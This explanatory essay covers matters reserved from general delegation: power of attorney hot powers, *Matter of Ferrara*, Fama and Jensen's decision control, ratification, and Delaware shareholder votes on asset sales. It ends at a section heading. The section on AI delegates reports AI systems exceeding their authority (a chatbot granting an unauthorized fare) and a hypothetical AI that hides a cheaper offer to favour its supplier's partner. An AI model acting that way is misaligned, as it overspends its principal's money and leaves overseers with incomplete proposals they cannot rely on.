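# Matters reserved from general delegation in corporate and institutional governance

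## What a general delegation covers and why some decisions are held back

People and institutions that act through others usually keep some decisions for themselves. These decisions are called reserved matters, and a general grant of authority does not cover them, however broad its wording. For example, suppose a woman signs a power of attorney, the document by which one person authorizes another to handle her affairs, and gives her nephew authority to do all acts that she could do herself. Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2006), a model law that US states can adopt, the nephew may sell her house on terms he finds agreeable. He may also sell one of her paintings, but he may not give it away unless the document expressly lets him make gifts.

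Giving away the painting requires express words, even though the house is worth far more, because a gift shrinks the woman's estate and brings nothing in, while a sale replaces the house with money. The drafters say they require express words because of the risk to the principal's property and her estate plan (her arrangements for who inherits what). Gifts are on a short statutory list of such acts, along with others like changing the beneficiary of an insurance policy. A foolish sale can still cost her more than a generous gift, and the drafters rely on the agent's general duties and liabilities to protect her from foolish sales.

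### Principal, agent and the reach of a general grant

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The agent must be loyal to the principal and stay within the authority given. Not all company directors and military commanders fit this definition, but they too act for somebody else under a broad grant of authority, and the same terms describe them well enough.

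General authority is power to act across a whole field without a separate instruction for each act. No principal can list every step in advance, so the law adds implied authority to do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of a courier who must drive a package across the country and may therefore buy gasoline at the principal's expense. The same text describes a case in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed a client's hospital admission form, which included an agreement to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to agree to arbitration, because estate planning does not reasonably include giving up the client's right to a trial.

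Implied authority therefore has limits even when no matters are reserved. Reserving a matter sets the limit in advance, whereas otherwise a court may have to determine it afterwards by asking what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood.

A private limit on an agent's authority binds the agent but may not protect the principal against outsiders. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop owner puts a manager in charge of buying stock and tells her privately never to order more than $5,000 worth. If a supplier who does not know about the limit accepts an order for $8,000, the owner will probably have to pay. The owner can then complain only against the manager, who broke her duty to stay within her actual authority. The aunt is better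 placed, because a gallery or a bank can read the power of attorney and see that it contains no gift clause.

An old rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, forbids a delegate to delegate further. The American Law Institute states a softer version, in which an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Under the model power of attorney law, too, the nephew can pass on his authority only if the document expressly allows it. The aunt presumably chose her nephew because she trusts his judgment, but that doesn't mean she would trust anyone he picked to deal with her house.

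### Three strengths of reservation

Reservations differ in how much they take away from the agent. The mildest kind requires only that the document expressly authorize the act. The agent may then do it alone and repeatedly, within any limits the document sets. For example, a nephew authorized to make gifts on his aunt's behalf does not need her approval for each one. Nearly all of the protection comes at signing, when the principal has to consider the specific act and decide whether to allow it.

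Under a rule of fresh consent, the agent must bring each proposed act to the principal, a colleague, or a body such as a shareholders' meeting, and wait for the answer. Whoever decides then knows the facts of the particular case, which nobody knew when the general authority was granted. But asking takes time, even in the many cases where the answer is obviously yes.

A principal cannot delegate certain acts at all. As the American Law Institute states the rule, an agent's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's. Making a will is the familiar example. A lawyer may draft a person's will, but a power of attorney ordinarily cannot authorize anyone else to make it for them.

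These strengths overlap somewhat. Agency law normally forbids an agent to deal with the principal as an adverse party, for instance by buying the principal's car for himself. The principal can consent, but a blanket permission is not enough. Her consent must concern either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. Consent to a single sale is fresh consent, while consent to a type of sale works more like an express grant. In either case, the agent must act in good faith and disclose the material facts, unless the principal already knows them or has made clear that she does not want to know them. A principal can also combine strengths. For example, the aunt might grant a power to make gifts but require her sister's agreement to each one.

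### Why the person who proposes should not also approve

The best-known economic account of this arrangement comes from Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They wanted to explain how organizations survive when the people who make the important decisions do not bear much of the financial result. Their answer begins by dividing a decision into four steps, which the purchase of a delivery van illustrates:

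- Initiation is the making of a proposal. An operations manager sees that the old van is failing, collects quotes and recommends one.
- Ratification is the choice of which proposals go ahead. Here the word means approval in advance.
- Implementation is the carrying out of the approved decision: the manager signs the contract, pays and collects the van.
- Monitoring is the measurement of how well the people involved performed, with rewards to match. Somebody checks a year later whether the van was worth its price.

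If the manager has general authority to buy equipment, she takes the first three steps herself. If the company reserves purchases above $20,000 to its finance director, the manager still finds the van, negotiates the price, writes the proposal and, once it is approved, signs and pays. Only ratification moves to the director. The company still benefits from the manager's knowledge of vans, and the director spends ten minutes on the purchase instead of a week. But the director sees only what the manager chose to put in the proposal, so any rule of fresh consent depends heavily on the duty to disclose material facts.

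A rule of fresh consent produces this pattern. Under an express grant, the principal instead ratifies a whole class of acts before any of them comes up. A ban on delegation also takes implementation away from the agent.

Fama and Jensen call the initiation and implementation of decisions "decision management", and their ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that managers who bear little of the cost of a bad decision are more likely to depart from the interests of those who do bear it. Their remedy is to give no one person exclusive rights over both the management and the control of the same decision. The same person may still propose one decision and approve another. They cite the standard accounting precaution that whoever sends out the bills should not receive or record customers' payments.

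A large company has too many owners for them to approve everything themselves, and most lack the knowledge to do so. Employees at every level hold detailed information about customers, machines or contracts that is difficult to pass upward. Shareholders therefore leave most approvals to a board and generally keep a vote on only a few matters, including the choice of directors and auditors, mergers and new issues of stock. The board in turn leaves most decisions to managers but keeps the right to ratify major initiatives.

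By the same argument, a small firm should reserve few decisions when one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, because a second approver would add cost and little insight. Such firms tend to be owned by the people who run them, so the people who make mistakes also bear the losses.

Fama and Jensen support their hypothesis by pointing to similar boards and approval hierarchies in corporations, large professional partnerships, financial mutuals (which their customers own) and nonprofits. This pattern is suggestive, but they do not measure whether organizations that separate the steps do better than similar ones that do not, and a common arrangement may survive partly because the law requires it. Their account also concentrates on conflicts of interest. An honest nephew may still give away the one painting that his aunt's will leaves to somebody else. A second person can catch honest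 mistakes as well as selfish ones, so there is a reason to reserve some decisions even when nobody suspects the agent.

### When the agent goes ahead anyway

The law sorts unauthorized acts by whether anyone can still rescue them. A void act has no legal effect from the start and, on the traditional view, later approval cannot give it any. A voidable act, in the sense used by the Delaware Supreme Court (2019), lay within the company's power but lacked proper authorization, so it can be set aside or saved. Later ratification saves it: the principal approves the act after the event, either in words or by behaving as though it were valid. (Lawyers thus use "ratification" for approval that looks back, where Fama and Jensen use it for approval that looks forward.)

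Large sums can depend on the distinction. *CompoSecure, L.L.C. v. CardUX, LLC* (Valihura, 2018), an earlier Delaware Supreme Court opinion in the same dispute, concerned a sales agreement between CompoSecure, a manufacturer of metal credit cards, and a firm co-founded by one of its directors. CompoSecure's governing agreement contained two clauses that might apply. One required the approval of the board, the investors and the majority of a class of owners for any deal with an insider. The other required similar approvals for contracts that committed the company to spend more than $500,000 in a fiscal year outside its ordinary course of business, and it declared any unapproved contract "void and of no force or effect whatsoever". CompoSecure obtained none of the approvals, but both sides treated the agreement as valid until a large order from Amazon raised the prospect of a very large commission.

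The trial court gave judgment against CompoSecure for nearly $17 million. Valihura agreed that the agreement was voidable under the insider clause and that CompoSecure had ratified it by its conduct. But if the $500,000 clause applied, the agreement was void and no conduct could have ratified it. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether that clause applied. Much the same approvals were missing under both clauses, but the results differed because of eight words of drafting.

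Delaware has since softened the rule. The Delaware General Assembly amended the statute on limited liability companies, which covered CompoSecure, to allow later ratification even of acts that were void when taken. The law firm Young Conaway (2025) reports a further amendment that allows implied ratification of such acts, so a company's conduct may now validate an act that it could not have validated in 2018. For corporations, Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* (2024) describes comparable procedures, through which the corporation, its stockholders or a court can cure a failure of authorization. These provisions keep businesses from losing sensible contracts over a missing signature, but they also make it slightly less risky to act before seeking approval.

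### Why the question arises for an AI delegate

An AI delegate is an AI system that takes actions with effects in the world on behalf of a person or organization, such as placing an order, sending a message or changing a file. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. The rules above therefore apply to software only by analogy.

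Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that the analogy is still useful because neither programmers nor principals can spell out everything they want. They imagine a principal who asks for a document to arrive by 10 a.m. and allows $100 for delivery. A human agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has been unreliable lately. If the agent spends $150 without authority, the agent owes the principal the extra $50. Software has no money to repay the principal and is not deterred by penalties. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, this strengthens the case for separate approval, since an AI delegate bears none of the financial consequences of its actions.

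Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, and an airline chatbot that authorized a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. These losses are small, and two anecdotes cannot establish how often such losses occur. But someone can also give an instruction as loose as "buy groceries" to a system with access to a company's bank account or customer records.

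As with the van, fresh consent protects the user only to the extent that the proposal is complete. In another of the paper's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI system finds it at $425 and at $450, but picks the $450 offer because the company that supplies the system has a deal with that seller. A user who sees only the $450 offer will probably approve it.

Speed adds a difficulty of its own. An AI delegate can take many actions in the time a person needs to read about one, often while nobody is watching. Monitoring may then come too late, which leaves ratification as the last step at which a person can stop an act that cannot be undone. Some present systems do pause and ask the user's permission for certain actions. If they asked about every action, though, the user would have delegated very little. Somebody has to choose which decisions to reserve, and older institutions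 have long experience of choosing. Five questions bring out what each of them has worked out:

- Which decisions does the principal hold back, and how strongly?
- Who decides them instead? It may be the principal, a colleague of equal rank, a superior or a vote of many people, and these differ greatly in what they know and how fast they can answer.
- What is the trigger? It can be the kind of act, as with gifts, or the size, as with CompoSecure's $500,000 limit, or the circumstances, such as a director's interest in the other party. A limit on size invites splitting, the division of one large act into several small ones.
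- What follows a breach? The act may fail, or it may stand and leave the agent liable. Sometimes nothing happens at all.
- How does the scheme fail in practice? At CompoSecure, at least three of the four disinterested directors believed that the chief executive had authority to sign, and nobody raised the missing approvals until the company had hired lawyers to fight the commission.

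## Powers of attorney: acts that need express authority

Many people sign a power of attorney so that a relative can manage their money if they become too ill to do so. Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, which let the nephew sell his aunt's house but not give away her painting, the agent's authority continues after the principal can no longer manage her affairs, unless the document says otherwise. This helps to explain why the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), which drafted the Act, chose the express grant, the mildest of the three strengths of reservation, over fresh consent. By the time someone proposes a gift, the principal may no longer understand the question, so she has to decide when she signs, perhaps years earlier.

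### What "all acts" includes

Under Section 201(c) of the Act, if a principal writes that her agent may do all acts that she could do, the agent receives general authority over thirteen subjects, including real estate, bank accounts, investments, insurance, lawsuits, retirement plans and taxes. The agent may then mortgage her house, settle her lawsuit or sell her business, even if the document does not mention those acts.

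Section 201(a) lists the acts that such a grant leaves out. *Don't Get Burned* (Chamberlain, 2023), an article for Colorado lawyers, explains that these are sometimes called "hot powers" because they are so powerful. Even with an express grant, an agent may not do one of these acts if another agreement forbids it. For example, the terms of a trust might bar an agent from amending it.

| Act that needs an express grant | What it could do |
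|---|---|
| Create, amend, revoke or terminate a trust during the principal's lifetime | A trustee holds property for the benefit of others. People often use trusts to pass on their wealth, so one amendment can redirect most of an estate. |
| Make a gift | The estate shrinks and gets nothing in return. |
| Create or change rights of survivorship | When one joint owner dies, the other takes the whole house or account, whatever the will provides. |
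| Create or change a beneficiary designation | Life insurance or retirement money goes to a different person when the principal dies. |
| Delegate the agent's authority | Someone the principal never chose may manage her money. |
| Waive the principal's right to a survivor's annuity | The principal may lose an income that would have continued after her spouse's death. |
| Exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary, for instance as a trustee | The agent gains control over property that the principal manages for other people. |
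| Disclaim property (states may leave this one out) | The principal turns down an inheritance, which then passes to somebody else. |

The drafters' reason for requiring express authority is the risk to the principal's property and estate plan. That reason fits most of the listed acts well, but it fits delegation and fiduciary powers less closely because the main concern there is who will make the decisions. Several of the acts cost the principal nothing during her lifetime. A change of beneficiary on a life insurance policy, for example, does not appear on a bank statement, and the former beneficiary may learn of it only after the principal dies.

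Before the Act, lawyers often could not tell whether general words covered such acts. McLeod (2000), in *What are the Limitations to an Attorney-in-fact's Power to Gift*, asked whether an agent in Minnesota could make gifts to himself, change the beneficiary of a retirement account or amend a trust, and admitted that he did not have the answers. In 1960 a New York court had read authority over "all other matters" so broadly that the agent became the principal's alter ego. Minnesota courts had long refused to let guardians undo their wards' personal choices without a court's approval. The drafters of the Act required express authority for such acts. This was stricter than their own 1988 model law, under which general authority over insurance had allowed an agent to name the beneficiary.

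States that adopt the Act can change the list. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), in force since July 2024, adds authority over the content of the principal's electronic communications and over foreign financial accounts. (According to a legislative analysis, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bills 4644 through 4646* (2023), 30 other states had a similar system.) An agent can read the principal's email without spending any of her money, so the list there seems meant to protect her privacy as well as her property. Michigan also allows a judge to authorize a listed act that the document does not mention, so a new decision can be made when the principal can no longer make one.

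Utah's list, in the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024), includes powers of appointment, which are rights to choose who will receive certain property. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Authority that requires specific grant*, an agent also needs express authority to appoint, remove or direct a fiduciary, or to act for the principal as a partner or manager in a business that she does not own alone. The other owners may have agreed to work with her and not with whoever holds her power of attorney. But a longer list makes it easier to leave out a power the agent will need. Chamberlain suggests that a principal who shares ownership of a company should consider granting the power to act in the business, and that power over fiduciaries can be useful when the agent is also next in line to run the principal's trust.

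### The bargain with banks

The drafters also had to deal with banks and others who refused to accept an agent's authority. Before they began work, the Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Trust and Estate Acts surveyed lawyers' groups that specialize in wills, trusts and elder law, and received 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions. NCCUSL reports that more than 70 percent of respondents agreed that a statute should require an express statement of gift authority. Similar majorities wanted the law to protect people who rely on a power of attorney and to penalize people who refuse to honor one. Sixty-three percent occasionally had difficulty getting others to accept these documents, and another 17 percent frequently did.

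The survey is good evidence of what practitioners saw going wrong, but it does not show how often agents make improper gifts or what principals themselves would choose.

Under section 120 of the Act, a bank or other outsider generally has seven business days either to accept a notarized power of attorney or to ask for a sworn certification from the agent, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. Once it has what it asked for, it has five more business days to decide. If the bank refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the other side's legal costs. In return, section 119 protects a bank that accepts the document in good faith. The bank need not investigate the agent, and it may rely on the agent's authority even when the agent is exceeding it, unless the employee handling the transaction actually knows of the problem.

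Suppose the nephew has no gift authority and asks a teller to move $10,000 from his aunt's account to his own. He may be making an unauthorized gift or reimbursing himself for repairs to her roof. The teller may refuse if she believes in good faith that he lacks authority, but she has no duty to find out. If the transfer was a gift, the aunt bears the loss until someone recovers the money from her nephew. Leaving out a gift clause therefore protects her less at the bank than it seems to, because the teller can't tell from the document what the payment is for.

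Because outsiders need not investigate, the drafters included other safeguards. They made the riskiest powers harder to grant, set out the agent's duties and liabilities, and allowed a wide range of people to ask a court to review the agent's conduct, including close relatives, likely heirs, beneficiaries named in a will and the principal's caregiver.

### Gifts to the agent and limits on size

A principal who grants gift authority has not necessarily agreed to let the agent give her property to himself. A second reservation, in section 201(b), by default bars an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant from creating an interest in her property for himself or for anyone he has a legal duty to support. The rule covers gifts, survivorship rights, beneficiary designations and disclaimers.

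A nephew acting as his aunt's agent is not her descendant, so he may not use an ordinary gift clause to give her painting to himself or to his six-year-old son unless the document also allows that. He may give it to a museum or to his adult sister if the gift meets the Act's other conditions. An agent has to judge whether a gift makes sense for the principal, and he is badly placed to do that when he would receive the gift himself.

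The drafters exempted close family so that, for example, a wife with gift authority could continue the couple's annual family gifts. They also observed that most agents are relatives who already have conflicts of interest, because they own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her. The exemption is convenient, but it makes the rule weakest where conflicts are common. A daughter with a gift clause can give money to herself at her brother's expense, limited only by her general duties as agent. A cautious parent can write a stricter rule into the document.

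Section 217 also limits the size of gifts. Unless the principal changes the limit, an agent with gift authority may give each recipient no more per year than the federal gift tax exclusion, the amount a person can give without using any of her lifetime tax exemption. Morgan Lewis' *IRS Announces Increased Gift and Estate Tax Exemption Amounts for 2026* (2025) puts the exclusion at $19,000 for 2026, and ustax.tools' *Annual Gift Tax Exclusion for 2027* puts it at $20,000 for 2027. The limit doubles if the principal's spouse agrees to treat the gift as coming from both of them.

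This limit is looser than it looks because it applies separately to each recipient and each calendar year. An agent who gave the maximum to ten people in 2026 would give away $190,000. The agent could also give one person $19,000 on December 31, 2026 and a further $20,000 the next day. The limit comes from tax law and is not tied to what the principal can afford, so a principal with $60,000 in savings could lose almost a third of it in a single gift within the limit.

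The agent's duties also limit how he uses his authority. Under section 217, every gift must be consistent with the principal's objectives if the agent actually knows them, and otherwise with her best interest. The agent should consider her property, her future needs, taxes, her eligibility for public benefits and her history of giving. Three duties apply whatever the document provides. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them and otherwise serve her best interest, act in good faith, and stay within the authority granted. Unless the principal changes the defaults, he must also be loyal, avoid conflicts that would impair his judgment, act with care, keep records and try to preserve any estate plan he knows about. An agent who violates the Act must restore the value of the principal's property.

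By default, the agent must disclose his transaction records only if a court orders it or if one of a few parties asks, such as the principal, her guardian or a protective agency. NCCUSL says the list is short to protect the principal's financial privacy. But a principal with dementia may have no guardian and be unable to ask for herself, and her relatives would then have to go to court to see the records.

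### Three requests to one agent

Suppose a widow with dementia has given her daughter a power of attorney that covers all acts but contains no express grants. The family asks the daughter to do three things.

The daughter can pay her mother's care home on her own, even if the bill is $9,000 a month, because general authority over personal and family maintenance includes paying for the principal's care. She may sell shares or even the house to raise the money. She may not make medical decisions for her mother, because the Act does not cover them.

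**Changing the beneficiary of a retirement account.** A widow named her son as the beneficiary of her retirement account, and the family now wants a grandchild to have the money. Her daughter, who holds a general power of attorney, cannot make the change. But the daughter's general authority over retirement plans does allow her to withdraw money, and if she empties the account to pay for her mother's care home, her brother will inherit nothing from it. Unnecessary withdrawals may breach her duty to preserve her mother's estate plan, but she need not preserve it when her mother needs the money.

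The daughter's authority to give the widow's nephew $5,000 depends on what the payment is for. If it is a birthday present, she has no authority to make it. If the widow had regularly supported the nephew and the money is for his college fees, the daughter can probably pay it as family maintenance. The drafters state that authority over family maintenance does not depend on authority to make gifts.

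An express gift clause would allow the $5,000 birthday present, because it is well under the annual limit. The daughter would still have to consider whether her mother would have wanted to make the gift, and whether it might endanger her mother's care or public benefits.

### *Matter of Ferrara*

Cases are harder when the principal has expressly granted a dangerous power. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided such a case under the state's power of attorney statute in *Matter of Ferrara* (2006). The legal database CaseMine reproduces the opinion.

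George Ferrara was a retired stockbroker living in Florida, with no wife or children. In June 1999 he signed a will that left his estate to the Salvation Army for its work around Daytona Beach and left nothing to any relative. He confirmed the will that August. In December he went into the hospital, and his brother John and his nephew Dominick became involved in his affairs. On January 15, 2000, Dominick flew with him to New York, where Ferrara moved into an assisted living facility. He was malnourished, weak and seriously ill.

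Ten days later Ferrara signed New York's standard power of attorney form, naming John and Dominick as agents who could each act alone. The printed form allowed gifts of up to $10,000 a year to a spouse, descendants or parents, a group that included neither agent. But a typed addition, which Ferrara initialed, authorized gifts "without limitation in amount" to John and Dominick.

Dominick had obtained the form from a lawyer he had consulted about his uncle's wishes. The notary, also a lawyer, was an acquaintance of Dominick and his wife and gave Ferrara no legal advice. She and Dominick generally agreed that he had explained the form to his uncle. She did not recall anyone using the word "gift".

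Ferrara died on February 12, about three weeks after signing. In that time Dominick transferred about $820,000 of his uncle's assets to himself, including IBM stock and about $300,000 in cash. He testified that his uncle had repeatedly said he wanted Dominick to have everything. Ferrara had not put this in writing, and the only other person who had heard him say it was Dominick's wife.

The Salvation Army learned of the will by chance, after a doctor contacted Ferrara's Florida lawyer about an unpaid bill. It sued to recover the assets and lost. The trial judge found that Ferrara had been competent and had signed the form properly, and held that the Salvation Army had to prove the gifts invalid. An intermediate court affirmed.

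The Court of Appeals reversed. The standard gift power required the agent to act in the principal's best interest, and the court held that this duty also applied to the enlarged power. It read "best interest" to mean carrying out the principal's financial, estate or tax plans, and not "unqualified generosity to the holder of a power of attorney", especially when the gift left the donor almost penniless and contradicted a recent will.

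The trial court then ruled for the Salvation Army. Counsel Stack's *In re Estate of Ferrara* (2008) records a decree of $830,127 against Dominick, his wife and his father. In 2008 an appeals court affirmed the decree and ordered the trial court to add interest, according to the decision on FindLaw.

### Is an express grant enough?

The express grant in *Ferrara* did not prevent the loss, and it gave Dominick a defense that two courts accepted. He eventually lost because he had a continuing duty to act in the principal's best interest, but by then the money was gone and the Salvation Army had spent years in litigation. Dominick still had the IBM stock, but he testified that he could not remember what had happened to any of the $300,000 in cash. Even when the duty is clear, an agent who has spent everything may be unable to repay it.

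The uniform Act might have served the Salvation Army less well. Section 201(b) bars a nephew acting as agent from benefiting himself, but the typewritten clause would probably have lifted both that ban and the annual limit on gifts. The dispute would then have depended on Ferrara's objectives, because section 217 puts the principal's known objectives ahead of his best interest. Dominick claimed to know exactly what his uncle wanted. A court might well have disbelieved him, since the will was less than eight months old. But the duty to preserve an estate plan applies only to a plan that the agent knows about, and Dominick testified that his uncle had never mentioned a will.

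One remedy would be to require an agent who gives himself the principal's property to prove that he did so without fraud or undue influence. The Salvation Army asked for this rule, but the Court of Appeals expressly left the question open. *New York's New Power of Attorney Law* (Goldfarb 2023) nevertheless cites *Ferrara* for the view that the challenger bears the burden of proof, which was the trial judge's position. The burden matters a great deal when the only witnesses to the principal's wishes are the agent and his wife.

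Ferrara could also have allowed gifts to Dominick only if his sister or a lawyer of his own approved each one. That might not have changed the outcome, but someone with no stake in the gift would have had a reason to ask about a will.

### Initials on a form that nobody reads

The layout of the uniform Act's optional form is meant to make principals think about each hot power. A principal can grant general authority over all thirteen subjects by initialing once, but each hot power needs separate initials, below a warning that these powers could significantly reduce her property or change who receives it at her death. NCCUSL hopes principals will take advice before granting any of them.

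Many people sign fill-in-the-blank forms without a lawyer, according to Craft, a law professor who supervises an elder law clinic in Alabama. A company's board can reserve the power to grant unusual powers of attorney, so that several directors look at the wording, but an individual may have only the prospective agent to explain the form. A tired or trusting person can easily initial all eight lines.

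New York tried a stronger warning in rules that took effect in 2009, which moved most gift authority into a separate document called a gifts rider. To authorize gifts totaling more than $500 a year, the principal had to sign the rider before two witnesses at the same time as the main form. Many believe *Ferrara* prompted the state to overhaul its law, according to the New York State Bar Association's guidance for lawyers.

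Ten years later, in a memorandum supporting New York's *Senate Bill S3923A* (2019), the bill's sponsor argued that the rider had failed. The sponsor wrote that an overwhelming number of practitioners and their clients had found that it did not make principals more aware of what they were granting. The sponsor also said that the forms were so long and complicated that people routinely signed them incorrectly, and that a mistake might be discovered only after the principal had lost the capacity to correct it. This is testimony from lawyers who wanted a simpler form, and the memorandum gives no count of errors or of gifts prevented, but a safeguard that often invalidates the wishes of careful people does harm.

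The legislature abolished the rider effective June 2021 and raised the threshold for customary gifts from $500 to $5,000 a year. Larger gifts still need express authorization, which now goes in a section of the main form. As Goldfarb explains, every power of attorney now needs two witnesses, neither of whom may be an agent or a permitted recipient of gifts. Under that rule, John and Dominick Ferrara could not have been witnesses, but the notary could have served as one, even though she was Dominick's acquaintance and gave his uncle no advice.

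## Shareholder votes on mergers, major sales and dissolution

State law determines what a company's board of directors may do on behalf of shareholders, who sign nothing like a power of attorney when they buy shares. *Megasubsidiaries and Asset Sales under Section 271* (Shukairy, 2006) explains how the Delaware General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest US companies, divides authority between the two. Section 141 gives the board very general authority to manage the company's business and affairs. Shareholders keep a few powers, including a vote on the sale of the whole business. Votes on deals are a form of fresh consent, which is practical because shareholders, unlike a principal with dementia, can always give or refuse it.

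### Who proposes and who approves

Delaware law requires a shareholder vote on four decisions that change the company itself, and the procedure is much the same for each. The board adopts a resolution in favor, and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it.

- **Merger (section 251).** The board of each merging company approves the agreement and declares it advisable, and each company's stockholders then vote. The company that survives the merger can usually skip its own vote if its charter and existing shares stay the same and it issues new stock equal to no more than 20 percent of the old.
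- **Sale of all or substantially all assets (section 271).** The seller's board settles the terms and the seller's stockholders approve them. The buyer's stockholders have no vote under this section.
- **Charter amendment (section 242).** The board proposes the new wording. If the change would harm the rights of one class of stock, that class also votes separately. Since 2023, listed companies have been able to make a few changes, such as increasing the number of shares they may issue, if more votes are cast for than against.
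- **Dissolution (section 275).** A majority of the whole board resolves that the company should close, and the stockholders approve. They can act without the board only if every stockholder with a vote consents in writing.

A majority of the outstanding stock is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast, because not voting has the same effect as voting no. Suppose a company has 100 million voting shares, and shareholders vote 45 million of them for a merger and 25 million against. The merger fails because it needed more than 50 million in favor.

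In Fama and Jensen's terms, the board initiates mergers, major sales and dissolutions, and shareholders decide whether to ratify them. Shareholders cannot force a merger on an unwilling board or rewrite the terms of a sale.

The list also omits cash purchases of other businesses, although shareholders can lose as much from a bad purchase as from a bad sale. A Delaware company can spend more than its own market value on such a purchase, and none of these sections gives its shareholders a vote. Stock exchange rules may require one if the company issues a lot of new shares to pay for the deal, but not if it borrows the money.

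### What "substantially all" means

Section 271 of Delaware's corporation law requires a stockholder vote on the sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. The legislature added "substantially all" in 1967 to prevent evasion, according to Strine (2004) in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.*, an opinion of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Without those words, a railway's board could sell its track, trains and stations, keep one signal box, and claim that it did not need a vote. Earlier versions of section 271 had made it easier to sell a whole business by requiring only a majority vote, whereas under the old common law a single stockholder could block the sale.

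Strine suggests "essentially everything" as a plain equivalent of "substantially all". But to decide how much of a company is for sale, courts must first measure the company, and there are many ways to do that. The leading test comes from *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (Quillen, 1974). A sale is beyond the board's power if it is out of the ordinary, involves assets "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation", and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. Judges usually split the test into a quantitative part, about how much of the company is for sale, and a qualitative part, about what sort of company will be left.

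Signal started as an oil company in 1922. By 1973 it also owned Mack Trucks and an aerospace business, both of which earned more than oil did. When the board agreed to sell the oil subsidiary to Burmah Oil for more than $480 million, Louis Gimbel, part of an investor group with 12 percent of the stock, sued to stop the sale. The subsidiary made up 26 percent of Signal's total assets and 41 percent of its net worth, but only about 15 percent of its revenue and earnings. Gimbel's expert valued the oil properties at $761 million, far more than the company's books showed. Quillen replied that even at that figure they made up less than half of Signal's assets.

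Gimbel also lost on the qualitative part of the test. Signal's charter still listed oil first among its purposes, but the company had been buying and selling whole businesses for two decades, so Quillen regarded such deals as part of its ordinary course of business. One director testified that many companies "go down the drain because they try to be historic".

Quillen was nonetheless concerned enough about the price to halt the sale on condition that Gimbel put up $25 million as security, as the Delaware Supreme Court's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc* (1974) records. The board had approved the sale at a meeting of about two hours, called on a day and a half's notice. At least three outside directors first heard of the deal when they arrived, and nobody had updated the valuation of the oil reserves. Signal still sold the subsidiary that year, for $420 million in cash, according to a later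 opinion on the legal database Justia. A board that does not need a shareholder vote must still decide carefully, but a shareholder has to go to court to enforce that duty.

### Three more sales

In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), by contrast, the Court of Chancery held that stockholders had to approve the sale. Plant Industries had agreed to sell a subsidiary that made steel drums, and planned to start making plastic drums instead. Quimbee's *Katz v. Bregman*, a summary for law students, reports that the subsidiary's share of Plant's pre-tax income had risen from 34.9 percent to 52.4 percent over several years. The subsidiary held 51 percent of Plant's assets and brought in about 45 percent of its sales. A rival bidder had offered a higher price, but the board said it was already committed to the original buyer.

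Strine calls this decision a striking departure from the words of the statute. He also suggests that the court had a narrower concern, which was whether Plant's remaining business could survive. The subsidiary had been Plant's only income-producing facility for four years, and Plant had recently sold other substantial assets.

In *Hollinger*, the newspaper publisher Hollinger International agreed to sell the group that published London's *Daily Telegraph* for $1.2 billion. Its controlling shareholder, a Canadian company run by Conrad Black, had only 18 percent of the equity but 68 percent of the votes, so a shareholder vote would have given Black's company a veto. The Canadian company's lawyers stressed the prestige of the *Telegraph*, whose owner could have dinner with the Queen, and argued that the sale would leave Hollinger International with the second newspaper in Chicago.

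Strine held that section 271 protects investors' money, not the social standing of a newspaper. The *Telegraph* group made up 36 percent of the company's assets at book value (their value in the company's accounts), 49 percent of its revenue and, judging by the bids for each, 56 to 57 percent of the combined value of its two main groups. In 2003 the *Telegraph* group produced 57 percent of the company's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), but the Chicago group produced 79 percent. These shares total more than 100 percent because the rest of the company lost money.

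The comparison with Chicago decided the case. If the *Telegraph* group was substantially all of the company, the Chicago group must have been too, and two separate parts of a company cannot sensibly both be substantially all of it. Black's company had also raised no objection in 2000, when Hollinger International sold most of its Canadian newspapers for more than $2 billion without a shareholder vote. The Canadian group had generated over half of Hollinger International's revenue.

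The most recent of the four cases is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Altieri v. Alexy* (2023), better known as the Mandiant case. Mandiant helped companies respond to cyberattacks and, after a merger in 2013, also sold FireEye products, which detected and prevented attacks. In June 2021 it sold the FireEye business for $1.2 billion without a stockholder vote, and its share price fell almost 18 percent on the news. A stockholder, Michelle Altieri, asked the court to void the sale and order a vote.

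The table sets the four sales side by side. The profit figures are pre-tax earnings for Signal and Plant and EBITDA for Hollinger International.

| Seller and business sold | Share of assets | Share of revenue | Share of profit | Vote needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal: oil and gas (1974) | 26% | About 15% | About 15% | No |
| Plant Industries: steel drums (1981) | 51% | 45% | 52% | Yes |
| Hollinger International: *Telegraph* group (2004) | 36% at book value; 56–57% of the two main groups at bid prices | 49% | 57% | No |
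| Mandiant: FireEye products (2023) | About 38% | 57% | Not in the court's order | No |

### Why 38 percent was not enough

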